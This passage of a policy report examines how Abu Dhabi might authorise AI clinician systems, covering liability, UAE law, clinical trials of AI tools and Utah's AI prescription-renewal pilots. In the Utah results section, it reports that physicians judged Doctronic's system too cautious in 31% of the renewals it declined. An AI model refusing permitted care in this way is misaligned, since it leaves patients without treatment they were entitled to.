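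The last row of the table presents the hardest problem. A regulator that authorises a system with a known error rate accepts that some patients will be harmed even when everyone follows the rules. If compensation requires proof that somebody was careless, those patients may get nothing. Patients harmed by a careful doctor's unlucky decision may also get nothing, but a hospital can estimate the harm from software in advance and set aside money for compensation.

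That sum might be small. Suppose the system renews 120,000 prescriptions a year and misses dangerous swelling in 1 renewal in 50,000. The hospital could then expect 2.4 misses a year. If one in ten misses led to a claim of 1 million dirhams, claims would cost about 240,000 dirhams a year, or 2 dirhams per renewal. If the true miss rate were ten times higher, the cost would be 20 dirhams per renewal, so an insurer that had promised to pay without proof of fault would have a strong reason to check the developer's evidence. DoH could require such cover as a condition of authorisation, but the hospital and the developer would still have to agree on who pays for it.

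### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, set out its own division of responsibility for clinical AI on 29 October 2026, nine days after DoH published its framework. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reported that this division built on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. The AMA says it aims for clear accountability that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

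The proposal divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The reasoning, as summarised in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), is that physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients, because much of how it is built and installed is outside their control. This largely applies to the physician in the lisinopril case, who chose neither the system nor the size of the sample.

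Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts. Under an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses. A developer could publicly accept responsibility while its contract requires the hospital to repay any damages. DoH might be able to deal with this without new federal law by refusing to authorise a system until it had seen the contract.

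Two weeks later the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for a product's harmful errors if they had required its use. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, whose inputs the physician may have no way to check.

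The AMA represents doctors, and its plan moves liability away from them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He added that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

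At least one developer says it already accepts liability for its AI's output. Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, which diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor reading the images. The company's founder, Michael Abramoff, welcomed an earlier AMA recommendation that developers of autonomous AI assume this liability, and said the company had been "advocating for and practicing" this for years. This is the company's own account, and a single diagnosis from a photograph is easier to insure than a conversation about side effects. Still, the example suggests that a developer with a narrow product can accept liability and stay in business.

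The AMA's plan does not fully fit AI clinician systems. The AMA began making AI policy in 2018, the same year as DoH. According to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, physicians then thought of AI mainly as medical devices and decision support. The AMA still distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Liability protection for physicians who use a product "as intended" makes sense for a doctor who follows a reasonable recommendation. But the hospital in the lisinopril case was paying the physician to watch the system, not really to use it. Protection broad enough to cover careless watching would remove one of her reasons to watch carefully.

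Abu Dhabi might do better to hold physicians responsible for the duties they agreed to and had time to perform, and to hold the hospital and developer responsible for the rest. DoH could write those duties into each authorisation, but it could not provide the legal shield the AMA wants, because federal law governs liability for medical errors.

### What UAE law leaves unsettled

The most basic gap is that the rules do not establish whether a prescription is valid if no licensed person issued it. If it is not, the pharmacist who filled the woman's renewal may have broken the law too.

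The definition of medical error causes a second problem because it compares people with their peers. An expert committee can judge a family doctor by what a competent colleague would have made of a puffy lip. It is less clear whom to compare the software with. A family doctor is the obvious choice, since the system does the same work. But a system that outperforms most doctors overall can still miss something that any of them would have noticed. If the committee looked only at the system's average performance, this patient would lose her claim because the system had done well with others.

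The claim might also fall outside medical liability. The UAE's 1985 civil code made people liable for harm from machinery under their control, or from other things that needed special care, unless the harm was unavoidable. A new code was due to replace it in June 2026. If courts applied a similar rule to software, the woman might not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would still have to decide whether the hospital or the developer controlled the program, since it ran on the hospital's computers but only the developer could change it.

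The patient's location could complicate things further, because many people live in one emirate and see a doctor in another. If the woman was at home in Dubai when she typed her message, the hospital would argue that the care took place in Abu Dhabi, where DoH had authorised the system. Dubai's health regulator might reply that an unauthorised system had treated a patient in Dubai. Until the two regulators agree, a cautious hospital would probably have the app check where patients are and send those outside Abu Dhabi to a doctor.

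## What trials show about AI doing clinicians' work

AI systems can probably do some clinical activities well enough to earn an authorisation, so the legal gaps matter. But the evidence is easy to misread, because studies with similar headlines test very different things. In some, an AI system treats actors playing patients. In others, it advises a clinician who makes the decision, or interviews real patients who then see a doctor. Very few test an AI clinician system, which is what DoH would authorise.

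### Simulated consultations

AI systems now match or beat primary care doctors in many simulated consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a video version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, with 15 professional actors playing patients in 100 scenarios. For each scenario, the actors consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and one of ten US physicians by video. Twenty other physicians rated the video version of AMIE at least as good as the ten physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, planning treatment and guiding an examination through the camera. It still had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotions and fast movements.

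The actors liked AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their conditions but preferred the physicians for rapport. A Google blog post on the same study, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), reports instead that AMIE compared favourably with the physicians on rapport. The paper's more mixed account is probably safer to rely on. The researchers had asked the physicians to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face to show, which may have made it harder for the physicians to build rapport.

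Other simulations cover longer treatment and harder diagnoses. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE planned care in 100 cases with several visits each. Specialists found its reasoning non-inferior to that of 21 primary care physicians, meaning that it was not worse by more than a preset margin. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. However, The Decoder describes a study of 120 simulated telemedicine visits in which experienced physicians outperformed another Google system, the AI co-clinician.

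A simulation lets researchers give everyone being tested the same patient, know the right answer and include emergencies without endangering anyone. But it can include only what an actor can perform. An actor can limp, wince or breathe hard but cannot make her lip swell, so the study by Nagda and colleagues cannot establish whether AMIE would notice the swelling that makes lisinopril dangerous.

Actors also know which symptoms they should have, whereas real patients may leave out an important one. A trial led by the University of Oxford shows how much this can matter. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, the researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reported that people who asked AI chatbots made no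 better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone, but people using the same chatbots did so in roughly a third at most.

The chatbots in that trial date from 2024, and current ones ask better questions, so the gap has probably narrowed. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care. A tool that leads patients through its questions may get more information from them than a chatbot that waits for them to say what they think is relevant. A developer that reports only how well its model answers written cases has not shown how well it works in conversation with patients.

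### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on whether AI advice improves patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, provide much of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and to warn of possible mistakes. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, but the later version runs in the background.

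*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covers about 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI support tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Both figures are relative reductions based on written records, so clinicians can rate better by writing fuller notes even if their patients recover no faster.

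In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult helped patients recover. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Each clinician stayed in one group because those who switched might apply what they had learned from the tool in visits without it. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

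Those raw rates slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of those in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect could therefore be a modest benefit or nothing. In absolute terms, it probably lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

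In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, titled its report *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), although the text also reports that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Most people with a sore throat recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so better decisions might still improve health over a longer period. But the tool made no detectable difference to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it.

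Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. The experts considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate. They rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The experts thought that only 28% of the clinicians' choices were justified.

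These results partly support both sides of the argument over autonomy. Clinicians failed to use a lot of good advice, but a system acting alone would have carried out the 42 doubtful recommendations. The sample covers only cases in which the tool had already raised a serious concern, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for routine work.

The trial also shows that agreement with clinicians can be a misleading measure of quality. Clinicians working without AI gave the proper treatment, which for some patients meant no antibiotics, to only 79 of 170 patients with a fever. A system that copied those clinicians perfectly would agree with them every time but be wrong for more than half of the patients.

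Rare harm is harder to study. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Even if a system doubled the rate of serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. DoH could reasonably ask for a randomised trial to find out whether patients generally do as well with a system as without it, but it could not rely on one to find out whether the system causes rare harm, for example by missing swollen lips.

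### AI interviews with real patients

On 8 October 2026, twelve days before DoH published its framework, Google announced that *The Lancet* had published a study of AMIE in a working clinic (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). An earlier version of the paper, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the trial. At a large primary care practice in Boston, 100 adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. Another physician watched each chat live and was told to stop it if the patient was at risk.

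The supervisors never had to stop a chat, although with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when a supervisor added or corrected something, including one when AMIE had described a past operation as being in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that this happened in up to six chats.

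Eight weeks later, three physicians read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and determined each final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities for 90% of the patients, in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. The 90% figure is the relevant one for a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider. The 56% figure is more relevant to an AI clinician system, because a system acting alone has to settle on one diagnosis, although one with access to test results would presumably do better.

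Even these figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the study judged AMIE against the opinion of a clinician who had often read AMIE's list first. AMIE did slightly worse on the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed, though the difference could be due to chance.

Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' own, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had large advantages, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read the information AMIE had gathered. No patient followed AMIE's treatment plans, because the researchers withheld them from both patients and clinicians. The study therefore shows that physicians found the plans reasonable, but not what would have happened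 to patients who followed them.

Two smaller findings matter for referral. AMIE's confidence rose during a typical chat, but it did not predict whether AMIE was right. A rule that sent patients to a doctor whenever the system reported low confidence would probably have missed many of its errors. The clinic had also screened out pregnancy and mental health problems, but two patients said during the chat that they wanted help with these, rather than with the reason recorded for their appointments. An authorisation that excludes certain patients would face the same difficulty, because it might become clear only partway through a conversation that a patient is excluded.

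The Boston study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the chats improved patients' care. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included such a group in a much larger randomised trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The participants were 2,069 patients, or relatives accompanying them, waiting to see a specialist at two hospitals in western China. One group used a chatbot called PreA alone, one used it with help from staff, and one did not use it. PreA took a history in about three and a half minutes and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

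The consultation that followed averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients also found communication easier with PreA, rating it 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44 without it. Specialists in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, although this comparison was not randomised.

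In the trial's most striking result, specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as useful for coordinating care as the other patients' reports. But the other patients' reports contained only age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, because patients did equally well with and without staff to help them, but this shows only that patients could use it unaided. Every patient still saw a specialist, and the trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

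A study in the United States may help answer that question. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice in online care for patients across the country. Palepu and Schaekermann described the study as ongoing in August 2026.

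### Systems that act alone on a single task

The strongest evidence for AI that acts alone comes from narrow tasks, and some of it is several years old. LumineticsCore, the eye-screening system whose maker accepts liability for its results, was tested on 900 diabetic patients at ten US primary care sites before its approval in 2018. Doctors did not need to review its results. Judged against expert readings of more detailed images, it caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

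ACCESS, a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, tested whether this kind of screening helps patients get care. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months. An autonomous system can therefore be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate than a specialist, because many patients never see the specialist. The trial did not follow participants long enough to show whether the AI saved anyone's sight.

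The evidence on skin lesions is less complete. Some English hospitals use DERM, software that assesses images of suspected skin cancers and can clear harmless lesions without a dermatologist seeing them. In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new treatments, supported using DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. One gap in the evidence is how well it works on black and brown skin.

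Follow-up calls resemble the lisinopril example more closely because they involve conversation. Dora, an automated telephone assistant, calls patients after cataract surgery and asks about pain, redness and vision. In a study of about 200 patients at two English hospital trusts, eye doctors listened in and made their own judgements. Dora identified 94% of the patients who the doctors thought needed further review, and cleared 86% of the rest. These figures again measure agreement with doctors, but the question had few possible answers and the operation usually goes well.

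Other companies have limited their systems to even safer work. Brodeur and colleagues note that Hippocratic AI's agents perform only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand patients over to nurses. They say clinicians check most current chatbots, unlike the earlier triage system from the British company Babylon Health, which operated autonomously across a wide range of symptoms and raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm.

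The successful systems all receive much the same kind of input every time, produce one of a few possible outputs and do a job for which experts can agree on the right answer. This supports DoH's decision to assess competence one activity at a time. It is also a reason for caution about general language models, which cover far more medicine than Dora but will respond to almost anything a patient says.

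### Whether the results apply to Abu Dhabi

None of these trials recruited patients in the UAE. Their results may still hold there, but some of the differences between the patients are large. The Boston study required patients to have English as their main language and to own a computer, because phones were not allowed. Many of Abu Dhabi's foreign workers would have met neither requirement. Penda's patients were young and mostly had infections. Only 136 of the 9,347 in the main analysis were over 55, so the trial provides very little evidence about a 58-year-old who takes a blood-pressure drug.

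AI Consult advised clinical officers with three years of training, while a similar tool in Abu Dhabi would often advise specialists, who might benefit less. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been fewer mistakes for AI Consult to catch than in a less organised clinic. The benefit in Abu Dhabi could therefore be smaller or larger than at Penda, depending on the hospital.

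The Chinese trial is more encouraging. About 15% of its participants had no more than primary schooling and 37% earned less than 2,000 yuan a month, and PreA shortened consultations for every educational and income group. The researchers designed it with patients, community health workers, nurses and doctors, and added features for people who read poorly. In a simulated comparison, the co-designed version did better than one trained further on local conversations between doctors and patients. Real conversations contain doctors' shortcuts and biases, which a model can learn. A hospital in Abu Dhabi might get more from designing its system with Malayalam, Urdu and Tagalog speakers than from training it on old consultations.

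Translation alone would not be enough, because a patient may understand a question and still not answer it honestly. Fewer than half of the Boston patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest, even though they were volunteers at their own clinic and a physician was on the call. Foreign workers in the UAE have more to lose, because a residence visa depends on a medical test that covers tuberculosis. A labourer who has coughed for a month might tell an app that it has been three days. Doctors face the same problem, but they can see whether a patient has lost weight.

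Medical records could help with some of this. AMIE had no access to them in Boston, whereas a system connected to Malaffi would have records of a patient's earlier tests and prescriptions in the emirate. Those records would not include tablets that a relative brought back from Kerala, for example, so the system would still have to ask patients what else they take.

The Boston study used Gemini 2.5 and PreA ran on a small version of GPT-4, and today's models are much more capable than either. Newer models would probably diagnose more accurately in any widely spoken language, so the older results are more likely to understate what AI can do than to overstate it. But a better model doesn't make a worried patient more candid or get a transcript to the doctor on time. In Boston, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the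 visit.

### The evidence for each activity

The table rates the evidence that an AI system can perform each activity for real patients. The ratings are judgements, and a result for one product may not apply to another.

| Clinical activity | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Strong | Tested without a doctor's review, and a randomised trial found that more patients completed screening |
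| Taking a history before an appointment | Strong for saving time, missing for health | One large randomised trial and the Boston study, but every patient was due to see a clinician |
| Follow-up calls after cataract surgery | Mixed | Good agreement with eye doctors, but only about 200 patients |
| Assessing suspected skin cancer | Mixed | Already in use, with too little evidence on darker skin |
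| Advising a clinician on diagnosis and treatment | Mixed | Better notes in Kenya, but no clear change in recovery |
| Deciding how urgently a patient needs care | Mixed | Conflicting results from the public's use of AI, and no emergencies in the Boston study |
| Diagnosing a new problem alone | Missing | Excellent results with actors, but clinicians saw the real patients |
| Managing a long-term illness alone | Missing | Simulated visits only |
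| Renewing prescriptions alone | Missing | None of these trials tested it |

The last row is a problem for Abu Dhabi because prescription renewal would be a natural first activity to authorise, but the trials have concentrated on diagnosis. Utah's prescription programme may produce some of the missing evidence, but it would need a comparison group to show whether patients do better or worse than they would have with a doctor.

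A hospital in Abu Dhabi could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign patients with stable blood pressure to renew lisinopril through the system or through the clinic, with a physician approving the system's decisions at first. After six months, it would compare the two groups' blood pressure, missed doses and side effects. About 800 patients would be enough to detect an average difference of 3 points in the upper blood-pressure reading, assuming typical variation between patients. To learn whether the system works equally well in Arabic, English and Malayalam, the hospital would need roughly that many patients for each language.

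## Comparable rules elsewhere and the claim to be first

The US state of Utah announced a test of AI prescription renewals nine months before DoH published its framework. The permitted drugs included lisinopril. Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic is the closest known precedent for Abu Dhabi's plan, and it is unusually well documented because the state has published the contract, some early results and its argument with its own medical board.

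### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah agreed to stop enforcing some existing laws for AI clinicians rather than write a new one. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax particular state rules for one company while the company tests a product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

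The parties signed the twelve-month contract in October 2025. Still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of existing prescriptions, and the Division promises not to pursue this as unlicensed practice. The Division also promises not to discipline the physician named on a renewal merely for relying on the AI, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

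A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions for anything more recent. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests. If the system finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can ask a physician to review it.

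The contract permitted about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. A later memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on lisinopril, metformin or the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and all three were on the list. According to the memo itself, kidney results matter for metformin and some blood-pressure drugs. Doctronic's system could ask the woman on lisinopril about her lip, but it might have to rely on her to report her potassium level.

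Physician review was to become lighter over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterwards. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

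The office later required 250 renewals in each group of medicines before that group could advance past the first step. This brings Utah closer to DoH's plan to assess competence one activity at a time. However, by the $3/n$ rule, 250 renewals with no dangerous errors would still rule out only rates of such errors above about 1.2%.

### Early results and criticism

Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of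 these cases.

The system would have renewed 72 out of 100 requests. The first physician would have questioned six or seven of those renewals, and about two would have remained in doubt after the second review. The second physician seems to have seen only the disputed cases, so that step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The office has since started an independent review.

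The state can reasonably defend the 91% figure on the grounds that doctors also disagree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. But the Kenyan trial showed that agreement with clinicians can be misleading when the clinicians are often wrong. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has also said that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients whom it turned away needlessly, but the May results would then describe a system no longer in use.

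Harm and benefit are both still hard to judge. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a physician was approving every renewal, the lack of incidents does not show how safe the AI would be on its own.

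On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it argued that the pilot was already safe because physicians reviewed every refill, and invited the board to examine the data. This answers the objection only for the first phase, because the board was also worried about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal.

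The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, focused on that later step in a June letter to the board. It argued that a high agreement rate does not prove that a system is safe to act alone. The College wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for some groups of patients.

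Another dispute concerned medical records. In its May memo, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to share it or take a free telehealth appointment. The office reasoned that clinicians often have little information when they approve ordinary renewals too. Busy clinicians approve refill requests in batches, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill using only their own dispensing records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. But the office conceded that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. Abu Dhabi could avoid much of this problem because Malaffi already links records across the emirate.

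The memo also shows gaps in the original review. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Four months after the launch, the office proposed deleting the liability disclaimer and exempting AI renewals from the cap. It also wanted the system to ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and a physician to see those patients after about 90 days. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list. DoH could learn from this to review applicants' terms of service as closely as their test results.

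### Utah's newer pilots

About seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in its first phase. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, and late that month the office said it still had to decide whether to continue. It is unclear whether the office has since extended the pilot.

Utah had meanwhile begun testing AI on a harder task, starting new treatment, which Doctronic's system does not do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's system assesses adults with acne from photographs and structured answers, then prescribes a cream or gel. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

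Accounts of Nolla's supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, and the system will then issue them itself for the next 500, with daily reviews afterwards. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes approval by two independent physicians at first, followed by weekly reviews. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a warning sign that should have stopped it. Doctronic would have missed that agreement threshold with its initial 91% but met it with the 97% it reached after second reviews. A regulator that sets such a threshold should therefore also specify whose disagreement counts.

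A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. Its system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Two other pilots, for routine refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by 8 October.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the programme, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that external evaluators have joined. Utah seems to have accepted part of its critics' case. Since Doctronic launched, the medical board has gained a working group that discusses proposals with the office before approval.

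### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Federal law requires a prescription drug to be prescribed by a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's main answer is that a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, which is convincing while the physician reads each renewal but less so once she checks only a sample.

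Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot also raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. The FDA could change its position under new leadership or after a serious injury, so a company that relies on the agency's current restraint is taking a risk.

The proposed Healthy Technology Act, whose current version Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state involved has authorised it and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it as a device. A developer would therefore need two permissions, much as one in Abu Dhabi probably would. The bill does not specify how a state should judge competence, or who should pay if the system harms someone. It has not become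 law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

The bill goes further than Utah has, because it would make the software itself the prescriber. It would also settle, for the United States, whether a prescription is valid if no licensed person issued it, a question UAE law leaves open. A broader proposal, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, would let AI developers obtain temporary waivers from federal regulations. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the waivers could last up to ten years, and Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have their own sandbox programmes.

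The FDA's device route is much older. The agency authorised LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye-screening system, in 2018. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal. Both systems do work that a specialist would otherwise do, so they are AI clinician systems by the definition used here, though very narrow ones.

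Developers are now trying to take broader systems through the same route. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its clinical AI platform, which it describes as the first built to deliver care in real time. Pennic (2026) reported in September that ARPA-H, a federal research agency, had awarded the company up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous agent for heart failure, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as partners. The goal is FDA authorisation, though the agent would still need separate permission to prescribe.

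### Whether AI should hold a licence

Bressman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that device rules suit fixed products and that general clinical AI needs something closer to a licence. A device reviewer can test LumineticsCore thoroughly because it performs one task on one kind of image. A general model can take a history, suggest a diagnosis and recommend a drug in the same conversation, and its developer may replace it within months. The version under review might be obsolete before the regulator had listed and tested every use.

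Licensing has long handled this kind of breadth in human professionals, and Utah has considered an AI version as one of four possible long-term models. Under that model, described in slides for the state's medical board, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle enforcement afterwards. The slides also mention about 40 new proposals for pilots. Negotiating 40 contracts, each with its own drug list and review phases, would be a lot of work for a small office, which is a practical argument for a more general permission.

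In its new policy, the American Medical Association rejects the idea that AI can be licensed as a physician. The American College of Physicians makes a related argument in its letter on Utah, saying that AI should complement clinicians' judgement rather than replace it, and that decisions about patients must remain grounded in professional judgement and accountability.

Accountability is probably the strongest argument against a licence. A doctor who ignores a patient's message about a swollen lip knows she may lose her income and reputation. Suspending a model's licence does not harm the model. Supporters of licensing can reply that the developer would lose money, and that regulators already license hospitals and pharmacies, which are not people either. But those licences depend on licensed people working there. An AI licence would need an equivalent, such as a named medical director at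 the developer who could lose her own licence for concealing a known fault.

Opponents can also argue that an exam designed for people may be a poor test of software, for the same reasons that trainees are an imperfect model. This counts against copying medical school, but supporters mostly rely on supervised practice, which would test the system on real work. Both sides also have interests at stake. Licensed AI could take work from the doctors the AMA represents, and developers would benefit from a permission broad enough to cover products they have not yet built.

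However, the AMA does not want AI to remain an assistant forever. Under its governance framework for agentic AI, released in October 2026 (also covered in Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*), AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Bruce reports that the framework includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. Together, the framework and the licensing policy suggest that a system could gain authority as its results improved, but a licensed person would remain in charge. Supporters of licensing also want authority to follow evidence, so the two sides are closer than the AMA's headline suggests.

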